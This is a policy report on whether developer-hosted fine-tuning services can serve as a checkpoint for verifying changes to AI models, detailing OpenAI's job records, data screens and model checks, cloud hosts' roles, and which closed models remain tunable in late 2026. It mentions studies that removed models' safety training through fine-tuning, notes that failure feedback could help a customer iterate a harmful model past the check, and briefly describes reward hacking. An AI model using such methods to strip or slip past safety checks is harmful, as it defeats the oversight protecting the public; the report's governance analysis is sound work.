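# Developer-hosted fine-tuning as a checkpoint for verifying changes to AI models

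## What is a hosted fine-tuning service, and why might it be a chokepoint?

A hosted fine-tuning service lets a customer adapt an AI model without ever possessing it. The customer uploads training data, and the model's developer trains a version of the model on that data. The developer then runs that version on its own computers and answers the customer's requests over the network. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has run such a service for years, but its developer guide *Model optimization* now carries a notice that the company is winding the service down. These services matter for AI regulation because outsiders can rarely see when somebody changes a model, and a hosted service gathers many such changes in one place. It may therefore be a chokepoint, a place that an activity must pass through and where somebody can observe or stop it.

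A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A developer first sets them in a very large and expensive training run. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It takes orders of magnitude less computing, data and expertise than the first run, according to Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. Developers fine-tune their own models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use the same technique to undo that work. In one of several demonstrations listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. A safety test therefore holds only for the weights that the tester examined,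 and a regulator who relies on such tests needs a way to learn whether the weights have since changed.

Most fine-tuning has more routine aims. An insurer, for example, might want a model to read claims forms, classify each claim and write the details into a fixed layout. In supervised fine-tuning, the insurer's staff pair past forms with the correct entries, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives those entries a higher probability when given such a form. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists classification and fixed formats among the best uses of the method. The service accepts as few as 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50.

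Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a grader, a program that scores whatever the model produces. The insurer's grader might give half a point for the right claim type and up to half a point for a sound explanation. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform draws several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the model learns depends on both the grader and the data file, so anyone checking the job has to read both.

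A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and only they are trained. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with an inner dimension of 4 together hold 80,000. Chan and colleagues report that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of about 10,000 and appeared to perform as well as full fine-tuning. Adapters suit a service with many customers because one copy of the base model can serve all of them.

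### Who sees what

The insurer could avoid the service by choosing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. It would train a copy of the weights on its own machines and keep the result, so the claims data would never leave the firm. The original developer could not see the data, the training or the later use of the model, and could not intervene if it heard of something it disliked. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that rate limits, withdrawal of access and output filters stop working once the user runs the model locally.

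With a closed-weight model, which only the developer and its chosen partners can run, the insurer has to upload its file. The developer then holds the training data, the identity of the account that sent them and the finished weights. It can also see how the insurer uses the model afterwards, because every request comes over the network. The insurer receives a model name to send requests to, and may not learn how the training worked. Chan and colleagues observed in 2023 that OpenAI did not disclose whether its service trained all the weights or only a small part, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the method still unspecified in June 2025. An outside inspector would have to get that information from the developer.

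Privacy terms somewhat limit what the developer can see. OpenAI promises not to train its own models on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in, and a reply in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* quotes a company policy of keeping fine-tuning data until the customer deletes the files. If an insurer deletes its file the day after training, an inspector might therefore have the finished model but not the data used to train it.

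The company that hosts a model is also not always the one that built it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS says it copies each developer's training and inference software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot access. AWS's *Customize your applications* adds that AWS does not share customers' data with model providers. If the insurer fine-tunes a closed model on Bedrock, a verifier would therefore need to ask AWS for records of the job, not the model's developer. These restrictions depend on commercial terms and can change. InfoQ (2026) covered a dispute over data sharing with Anthropic for its model Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, in which the security researcher Chris Farris argued that AWS had given up the neutrality that made Bedrock valuable. That dispute concerned customers' use of the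 model, not their fine-tuning jobs.

Hosting alone also doesn't prevent customers from fine-tuning a model privately. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) uses the term "gray-box" for models that customers can tune only in the ways a provider's interface allows, and describes them as typically open-weight models hosted by a service provider. An insurer that wanted to avoid the service's checks could download the same weights and train them on its own hardware. The service can hold customers to its checks only if the weights are closed.

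### From structured access to model access

The idea of letting outsiders modify a model without giving it to them goes back at least to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). *Structured Access* describes a model as both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to publish. Shevlane thought this question had no good answer for software with both harmful and harmless uses, because the information users need to run the model at all also lets them misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about what their chatbot DialoGPT might write, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it for anything. Structured access lets people use a model without getting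 the file, typically by keeping the model in the cloud.

This requires two kinds of control in Shevlane's scheme. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, any user can train away the use controls built into it. Shevlane reviewed methods for making a downloaded model resist fine-tuning, but called control over software on users' own machines an uphill struggle. A cloud service could permit some changes and refuse others. OpenAI was then still planning to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3, and Shevlane suggested that modification could happen at arm's length, "with the developer vetting proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds." He compared structured access to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen the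 orders first.

Later authors made this point mostly in passing, while arguing about open weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that developers keep control over the interaction when they offer fine-tuning through an interface, but give it up if they publish the weights. Chan and colleagues wrote mainly about the danger of ever cheaper fine-tuning of downloadable models, but added an appendix on models that can't be downloaded. They wrote that fine-tuning through a developer's interface gives providers "the option of oversight and installing safeguards, such as data filters." They also claimed that this would ensure that customers do not fine-tune for malicious ends, which goes beyond their own evidence, since they concede in their introduction that such filters may be easy to get around.

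"Option" is the more careful word because a developer can decline it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a case where declining makes sense. A developer that plans to publish its weights may first open a fine-tuning service as a rehearsal for the release. It will typically leave the training data unrestricted to see what people would do with the model. This service would look the same from outside as one that screens training data, even though it screens none.

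By 2024 some researchers were treating access to AI models as the thing to govern. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), on the auditing of AI systems, placed fine-tuning access between query access and possession of the model's weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, divided an access decision into the aspect of the model offered, the style of access (such as fine-tuning) and the group that receives it. They warned that publicly releasing weights can leave decision-makers knowing less about who uses a model and how. They recommended that organizations consider fine-tuning interfaces as a reversible way to support more uses. Such access is reversible because a developer can switch off the service, which it can't do with weights that others have copied.

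An obvious objection to hosted fine-tuning is that it concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane answered that publishing weights distributes less power than people suppose, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly suggested that a multi-stakeholder body decide which researchers get access to a model. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because outside rules only bind a developer if outsiders can check whether the developer follows them.

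### Declarable, inspectable, exclusive

Most of this literature concerns what a developer can see and control. A regulator or treaty inspector who wants to use hosted services as a checkpoint needs more than that. The claim that such services are a chokepoint combines three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

One condition is that fine-tuning jobs are declarable, meaning that each job leaves a record the host can pass to an outside authority. This looks like the easiest condition to satisfy. To start a job at OpenAI, a customer must specify a base model, a training file and a method, so the main entries of a declaration exist before training begins. But the base model may itself be the product of an earlier job, so a useful declaration has to trace every earlier job back to the original release. The host also writes the records, so a verifier cannot tell from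 a list of jobs whether any are missing.

Jobs must also be inspectable, meaning that someone can examine the data and the finished model well enough to detect a harmful change. Developers have both, and OpenAI, at least, examines them between upload and use. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reproduces a job log that shows a safety evaluation. It is more doubtful that such checks are good enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Even when a developer can inspect a job, a verifier may not be able to, because of the privacy terms and deleted files described above.

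Exclusivity is the claim that the service is the only way to change a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Unlike with the other two claims, no feature of the service can make it true. In Shevlane's DNA comparison, screening by laboratories works as long as customers need the laboratories. He noted that as synthesis machines became more widely available, some people were already calling for manufacturers to build locks into them. For AI models, open weights are the most visible way to bypass the service.

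*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that restricting open weights is the wrong focus, because fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models, and that oversight should move to the computing infrastructure on which all training runs. Closed models do have this weakness, but open ones are harder to police. Removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, and it cannot be reversed, whereas a developer that discovers a harmful model on its own service can shut it down.

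A regime needs all three properties because each prevents a failure that the other two cannot. If jobs are inspectable but nobody has to declare them, the host can choose which jobs the inspector sees. If the host declares every job but the inspector cannot open any, the inspector may be unable to tell an insurer's claims model from a model for planning attacks, because their entries in the register look similar. Without exclusivity, people who want to avoid the register and inspections can fine-tune elsewhere.

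Let *e* be the share of harmful customizations that pass through hosted services, *d* the share of those that the hosts declare, and *i* the probability that inspecting a declared job exposes the harm. The regime then catches a share *e* × *d* × *i* of harmful customizations. If each is 90 percent, it catches about 73 percent, and if any is zero, it catches nothing. Because *e* covers only harmful customizations, it could be close to zero even if hosted services handled 95 percent of all customization. Someone planning an attack has much more reason to avoid inspection than an insurer customizing a model to process claims forms.

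## What happens to a fine-tuning job between upload and use?

Suppose the insurer asks OpenAI to fine-tune a model on 500 old claims forms. The insurer's staff put the forms and their correct entries into a text file, one example per line. They may write the entries themselves or collect them from a larger model, which OpenAI suggests as a way to teach a small model to match a larger one on a specific task. An inspector who read the file might not be able to tell whether the entries came from the staff or the larger model.

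The insurer uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and provides that identifier when starting the job. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the insurer can add a validation file, a second set of examples that the platform uses to measure progress. The insurer can also set the number of epochs (full passes through the training data), from 1 to 50, or let OpenAI choose.

When a fine-tuning job starts from a model that was already fine-tuned, the record of that job is incomplete. Suppose the insurer trains a model on claims forms in March, then trains that model further on letters to policyholders in June. The June record lists the March model as its base and the letters as its data. To see the claims forms, an inspector has to find the March record and its data file. If the insurer has deleted that file, the inspector can't recover the forms from the June record.

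### Screening and training

The job starts with a stage that OpenAI labels "validating files", then waits in a queue and runs. In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI says that the training data must first pass an automated screen for product safety, and that it screens the test data too. Its current guide to supervised fine-tuning describes only the later check on the finished model. The data screen runs when the customer starts a job, not at upload, so an account can hold files that OpenAI has never screened. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay. OpenAI apparently doesn't repeat the screen for each new job, so a reused file might have passed under an older version of the screen.

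During supervised training, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, which is a full, usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch. Customers want checkpoints because a model sometimes improves at first and then starts memorizing its examples. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs, so a ten-epoch job leaves the insurer with three models it can use. A register with one entry per job would undercount these models. The supervised guide does not specify whether OpenAI runs its model check on all three or only on the last.

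The job record that OpenAI returns to the customer has 19 fields. They include the customer's organization number, the base model, the identifiers of the data files, the method and its settings, the start and finish times, the number of tokens (pieces of text) billed, and the name of the new model. The customer can attach up to 16 notes.

None of the 19 fields holds a hash of the data or the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. With a hash of the data, an inspector could later confirm that a file from the insurer's archive was the one OpenAI had trained on. An identifier only points to a file on OpenAI's servers, and it points to nothing once the customer deletes that file. OpenAI may keep hashes that customers don't see.

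The record includes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. OpenAI says repeating a job with the same seed and settings should give the same results, though they may differ in rare cases. An inspector could therefore ask OpenAI to rerun a suspicious job and compare the two models, if the data file and the base model still exist.

### The model check

After training, OpenAI tests how the new model behaves in 13 categories. Three cover hate and threatening harassment, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content, including one for content involving minors. Violence, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies have one category each. The last two cover sensitive and highly sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many evaluated examples fail in any category.

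If the thresholds are percentages, a model passes only if its failure rate is at or below the threshold in all 13 categories. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI evaluates 200 examples per category and tolerates a failure rate of 2 percent. A model that fails 5 of the 200 violence examples and none of the others stays blocked, because its failure rate for violence is 2.5 percent. Its overall failure rate is only about 0.2 percent (5 of 2,600 examples), so it would have passed if the 2 percent threshold applied only to the combined score.

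OpenAI's guide doesn't give the real thresholds, the number of examples, or the test prompts. Keeping the prompts private makes sense, since a customer who had them could train a model to pass. But a verifier would need all three to interpret a record that a model "passed". The categories also look like a list for moderating offensive or harmful text. None is specifically for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, two common worries about frontier models, though some of that help would presumably count as instructions for illicit acts.

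When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer in which categories and suggests using that information to improve the training data. This helps an insurer whose harmless model failed the violence category because so many claims involve injuries, but it equally helps someone trying to get a harmful model through. A model that passed on the sixth attempt therefore deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first, so a declaration should cover blocked jobs as well as successful ones.

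The results go into the job's event log, where, according to the guide, they appear as entries of the type "moderation_checks". But OpenAI's *List fine-tuning events*, the technical reference for the same log, allows only two types, "message" and "metrics". One page is probably out of date. The discrepancy is small, but a regulator who wanted to collect these results automatically would first have to settle the format with OpenAI.

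The check can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model failed the check even though an earlier model trained on the same dataset, with the same seed and settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again and that new jobs should work. The report suggests that a useful record would state which version of the check a model passed, though one customer's report can't show how common such reversals are.

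### Use, custody and identity

If the model passes, the insurer can start sending it claims forms. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists commands that let customers create, pause, resume or cancel a job and look up its events and checkpoints, but it lists no command for downloading weights. OpenAI promises that only the customer can use its custom models and that OpenAI doesn't share them with anyone else. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* describes how the owner of a customer's organization can give the organization's other projects access to a fine-tuned model, so the team that uses a model may not be the team that trained it.

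OpenAI knows the customer mainly as an account. The job record contains an organization number, and OpenAI also holds account and billing information. These can connect several jobs to one account, but they don't establish who is behind it, and a customer with two accounts would look like two customers. Neither the supervised guide nor OpenAI's *Safety checks* includes proof of identity as a step in the process. A regulator who wanted to know who is really behind each job would probably have to require it.

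The people who use the insurer's model are even harder to identify. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a stable code to each user's requests, preferably one that hides the user's name or email address, so that OpenAI can block one abusive user without blocking the whole business. OpenAI also sorts requests by risk, warns organizations that repeatedly exceed a high threshold, and cuts them off if they continue, usually after seven days. It describes this procedure for GPT-5 and later models, but its guides offer only older models for fine-tuning, from the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. It is unclear whether the procedure also applies to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

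Ordinary logging covers fine-tuned models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. OpenAI approves some customers for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of these logs.

That arrangement doesn't cover fine-tuning. OpenAI marks uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and evaluations as ineligible for it and keeps all three until somebody deletes them. Even a customer on the strictest privacy terms leaves a data file and a job record behind. The customer can delete the file, or set an expiration time when uploading it. An inspector who arrives six months after a job will often find better evidence about training than about use, as long as the customer had no reason to delete the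 training records.

OpenAI may use customers' data for its own purposes only if they opt in, and it offers a discount on the resulting model to those who share data from a reinforcement fine-tuning job. Most customers will not have agreed to any use beyond the service itself, so a rule that gave inspectors access to the data would need its own legal basis.

Storage location can complicate access further. OpenAI customers can choose the region where their fine-tuning content is stored, but the company may keep account and billing information elsewhere. An inspector might therefore need one country's help to read the training file and another's to learn who paid for the job.

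### When the customer supplies a grader

For a reinforcement job, the insurer uploads claims forms without answers and supplies a grader. OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders that compare the model's answer with a reference text, run a short Python program, or ask another AI model for a score. The insurer can combine several of these in a formula. The program must be smaller than 256 kilobytes, finish within two minutes and run without internet access. The scoring model must be one of nine OpenAI models. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, customers can't use human graders, other companies' models or models they have fine-tuned themselves.

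These limits frustrate some customers, but they make inspection easier. The job record contains the grader's full program or instructions, and everything it depends on runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could rerun the grader on any answer an inspector chose and show what score it would have given. With a panel of human graders, an inspector would have to rely on the panel's memory or notes.

The data file reveals much less in a reinforcement fine-tuning job than in a supervised one. The same 500 claims forms could train a model to assess claims fairly or, with a grader that gives points for every rejection, to turn down valid ones. Screening only the forms would not distinguish the two jobs. OpenAI's page on graders lists technical limits but doesn't describe any screening of what a grader rewards.

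Even the forms and the grader together don't establish what the model learned. A model can learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the insurer's model might learn that the scoring model gives long explanations high scores whether or not they are correct. OpenAI advises customers to check for this by comparing the grader's scores with human experts' judgements.

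Reading the answers that earned the rewards would help an inspector, but there are many of them. OpenAI reproduces a log entry from step 10 of 20 in a real job. According to the entry's totals, the model wrote about 500 training answers in that step, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each, and 20 answers to validation prompts. At each validation step, OpenAI saves the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores in a separate evaluation record. The guide doesn't mention an equivalent record for training answers. An inspector might therefore get only the 20 validation answers from that step, and not the 500 or so training answers that shaped the weights.

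OpenAI has scheduled the product that stores these evaluation records to shut down on November 30, 2026, and its notice doesn't explain what will happen to the records. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average validation scores, which may not be the latest. A customer can pause a job to try the current version of the model, which OpenAI first puts through its normal safety screening. OpenAI screens the finished model for the same 13 categories as a supervised one.

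### When a cloud company runs the job

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own checks on fine-tuning jobs there. It evaluates the training data when the customer imports it, and the job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm it found and doesn't charge for the failed job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

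Microsoft also keeps the records. It stores the training data in the customer's tenant, a part of the cloud set aside for that customer, and reserves the data and the fine-tuned model for the customer's exclusive use. The customer can delete both at any time and can add a layer of encryption with a key it manages. On these terms, OpenAI would have neither the training data nor the fine-tuned model. If a regulator asked OpenAI to list every fine-tuned version of one of its models, the list would probably omit the versions trained on Azure.

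The same division applies on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS rather than the developer would hold the records. If the insurer fine-tuned one of Anthropic's models there, Anthropic could describe the base model but not what the insurer did to it. Google both builds the Gemini models and runs Vertex AI, the cloud service through which businesses use them, so it would hold both kinds of record. Bedrock and Vertex AI may not have checks like Azure's, so a regulator would have to find out what each service screens, how it identifies customers and how long it keeps the results.

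The table lists the records from a job on OpenAI's own platform. For a job on Azure, Microsoft would hold the data file and the fine-tuned model instead.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | How long | What OpenAI's guides leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Data file | OpenAI, and the customer if it keeps a copy | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Whether OpenAI keeps a hash after deletion |
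| Start of job | Job record, with the base model, settings and any grader | OpenAI; the customer can retrieve it | Until somebody deletes it | How a customer deletes a job record |
| Data screen | Pass or fail | OpenAI | No stated period | Criteria, and the version of the screen |
| Training | Up to three checkpoints | OpenAI | Usable until OpenAI retires the base model | When OpenAI erases the weights |
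| Validation (reinforcement jobs) | Prompts, answers and scores | OpenAI; the customer can view them | Until somebody deletes them, with the product due to close on November 30, 2026 | Whether OpenAI keeps the training answers |
| Model check | Results by category | OpenAI; the customer can view them | No separate period | Thresholds, test prompts, number of examples and version of the check |
| Use | Prompts and responses | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days; some customers can opt out | Whether the risk procedure for GPT-5 covers fine-tuned models |
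| Customer account | Account and billing details | OpenAI | No stated period | Whether anyone verifies the customer's identity before training |

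## Which closed models can customers fine-tune today?

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that ordinary customers can fine-tune the newest model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A year earlier, they could fine-tune Google's. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared how eight developers handled their model weights. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their strongest models, so anyone could fine-tune those without a fine-tuning service. The other five kept the weights of their strongest models private. Of these, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune some closed models through a host, while the institute listed no such service for xAI or Alibaba.

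The models customers could fine-tune were usually well behind the best ones the developer sold. OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison was GPT-5, but its customers could fine-tune only three sizes of the older GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, the small reasoning model o4-mini. Anthropic's strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku. Google, however, showed that a developer can host fine-tuning of its best model. It offered supervised fine-tuning of five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute treated as Google's frontier model.

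### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. For example, an insurer that last used its fine-tuned claims model in April 2026 could not train another after July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

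OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster than training. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." This fits the insurer's case reasonably well. The insurer wanted fine-tuning partly to get claims into a fixed layout, and a model that reliably follows formatting instructions may not need the training.

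Neither the email as Sawers quotes it nor OpenAI's public notices give usage figures. The claim also concerns a service that never listed GPT-5 or anything later, so falling use of GPT-4.1 fine-tuning is weak evidence about how many customers would fine-tune GPT-6.2 if OpenAI let them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, which now has the closure notice at the top, called fine-tuning one of developers' most requested features.

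OpenAI has already cut back its fine-tuning service ahead of the closing date. On October 23, 2026, it retired o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and the fine-tuned versions of both. OpenAI had listed o4-mini as the only model for reinforcement fine-tuning, so nobody should have been able to start a reinforcement job there since then. In December, active customers can still fine-tune GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini on example answers, and GPT-4o for tasks with images. They can also use direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to each prompt.

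On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A customer who fine-tunes a model on January 6, the last day allowed, can expect to use it for eight days. One participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had predicted six months' notice for GPT-4.1, in line with OpenAI's published policy. OpenAI gave three months, and Digital Matters found no explanation in the notice.

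OpenAI recommends replacing all four models with GPT-6 Luna, which customers cannot fine-tune. The insurer could move its prompts to Luna but would lose its fine-tuning.

OpenAI launched its newest model, GPT-6.2, in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). That was about 19 months after GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and retires it on December 11, 2026. It has never put GPT-5 on the public list of models for fine-tuning.

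### Google, Anthropic and Amazon

Google's position is harder to establish, because its documentation and its customers' experience don't quite match. In April 2026 a customer with fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked on a Google forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do when that model shut down. No Gemini 3 model was then open to fine-tuning. By June 14 that had apparently changed. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported that Google's documentation covered Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as well as the 2.5 models. (The "Pro" in the headline is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

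The same month, another customer wrote in *Allowlist request* that only the 2.5 models appeared in the fine-tuning menu. The customer understood that Google reserved 3.1 Flash-Lite for approved projects, and asked to be added. Both accounts could be accurate if Google documents models that only some customers can use. Such an approval requirement would be useful to a regulator because Google would have some idea of who the customer is and what the model is for before training starts, whereas under its ordinary process OpenAI knows the customer mainly as an account.

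This is the clearest case of a closed-model service opening up in 2026, and it covers the lighter Flash models. Meanwhile, Google is phasing out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one frontier-class model that customers could tune. From December 1, 2026, it sends Gemini API requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Fine-tuning runs through Vertex AI, which may keep a different timetable, so some customers may still have their tuned 2.5 Pro models. Google's newest generation is Gemini 4, which Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists for a coming price change. If Google has not extended fine-tuning since June, the gap between its newest models and the ones customers can tune has grown from nothing to roughly a generation, and more if one compares its large models with its light ones.

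The rerouting also creates a small problem for declarations. After December 1, requests for "gemini-2.5-pro" go to a model with different weights than before, so a register that records base models only by name could point to the wrong model.

Anthropic's entry has barely changed. Amazon opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model, to all Bedrock customers on November 1, 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) said that no other fully managed service could fine-tune Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku in June 2026. Seven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no other Claude model on Amazon's list. Whether Amazon still offers it in December is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model in the institute's comparison, had a tentative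 retirement date of November 30, and Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its successor. Claude 3 Haiku is therefore more than two years old, while Anthropic has replaced its frontier model at least once in half that time.

The institute's comparison left out Amazon, which builds its own closed models under the name Nova. AWS lists several for supervised fine-tuning, including the first-generation Nova Pro, but only Nova 2 Lite from the second generation. Customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning on Nova 2 Lite, with up to 20,000 prompts per job, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. With o4-mini gone, Nova 2 Lite is the clearest remaining example of a closed model that customers can tune this way. Because Amazon both develops and hosts Nova, a verifier would at least know to ask Amazon for the records.

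| Developer | Strongest model, November 2025 | Strongest tunable model, November 2025 | A newer model by late 2026 | Latest evidence on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1; o4-mini for reinforcement | GPT-6.2 | GPT-4.1, for active customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, as reported in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's list in June 2026 |
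| Amazon | Not compared | Not compared | Nova 2 generation | Nova 2 Lite, on Amazon's list in July 2026 |

OpenAI's row covers only its own platform. In May 2026, Microsoft offered supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through Azure, and OpenAI's closure notice concerns its own self-serve service. Customers might therefore keep fine-tuning GPT-4.1 through Azure after OpenAI stops accepting jobs. Microsoft would then hold the records of those jobs, and a regulator monitoring only OpenAI would think the fine-tuning had ended.

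### Customization by agreement

Large customers may still be able to negotiate a contract for OpenAI to train a model for them. OpenAI has run a program for building custom models with particular organizations, and announced its expansion in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). In May 2026 it added the closure notice to that announcement too. The notice says that the fine-tuning platform is closing but doesn't mention the custom models program, and the schedule on the deprecations page refers specifically to "self-serve" fine-tuning. OpenAI may have ended the custom models program as well.

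OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-5 and o3 under private agreements, but the evidence is weak. Its retirement notice for the two models covers fine-tuned versions, as reported in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), although its public fine-tuning service never listed either model. The mention of fine-tuned versions could just as easily be standard wording, since nearly the same sentence appears in the notice about GPT-4.1.

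OpenAI tells developers that they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A customer willing to pay could therefore keep using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 after January 14, though OpenAI does not mention fine-tuned models in that offer.

These arrangements are few, but they matter to a verifier. Anyone can look up which models a public service accepts, but a contract between OpenAI and a bank may leave no public trace. If developers customize their strongest models for anyone, it is probably for customers of this kind. A declaration rule limited to "fine-tuning services" could miss them, so a safer rule would cover all training that a developer does on a customer's behalf.

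### What the gap does to the chokepoint claim

Most of the experience with hosted checks comes from models that were already behind the frontier when customers tuned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception, and the institute noted Google's safety mitigations for it but did not measure how well they worked. A good record with the other models would not necessarily carry over to a stronger one. If a data screen misses one harmful job in a hundred, a customer whose job gets through on Claude 3 Haiku ends up with a harmful version of a small model from 2024. The same miss on a model that can carry out long technical projects unaided could do far more damage, so the developer would need a better screen to be equally safe.

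The present situation is in one respect stricter than the rule under discussion. Customers cannot fine-tune GPT-6.2 at all, so an inspector has no customer jobs to examine. Only the developer's own training and any private agreements remain. If developers kept this restriction, a checkpoint for customers' jobs on frontier models would have almost nothing to check.

Some customers who used to fine-tune will stop training altogether, as OpenAI's explanation implies. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thinks most companies now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model, while a few, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, train more than ever, with specialist teams and their own computing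 clusters. If Voss is right, the companies that train most are among those least dependent on a hosted service. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the approach Voss says most companies are taking, and he offers opinions and examples but no count of customers.

Other customers will look for a new host or train an open-weight model themselves. In *Request*, Austin asked Google for access to Gemini 3.1 fine-tuning on behalf of the company TypeScience. Someone who ran a Korean-language editing service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in support, saying that without a path to Gemini 3 they would have to begin the "painful process" of moving to different platforms and models. This is only one customer, who could have meant Bedrock as easily as a rented server by "different platforms".

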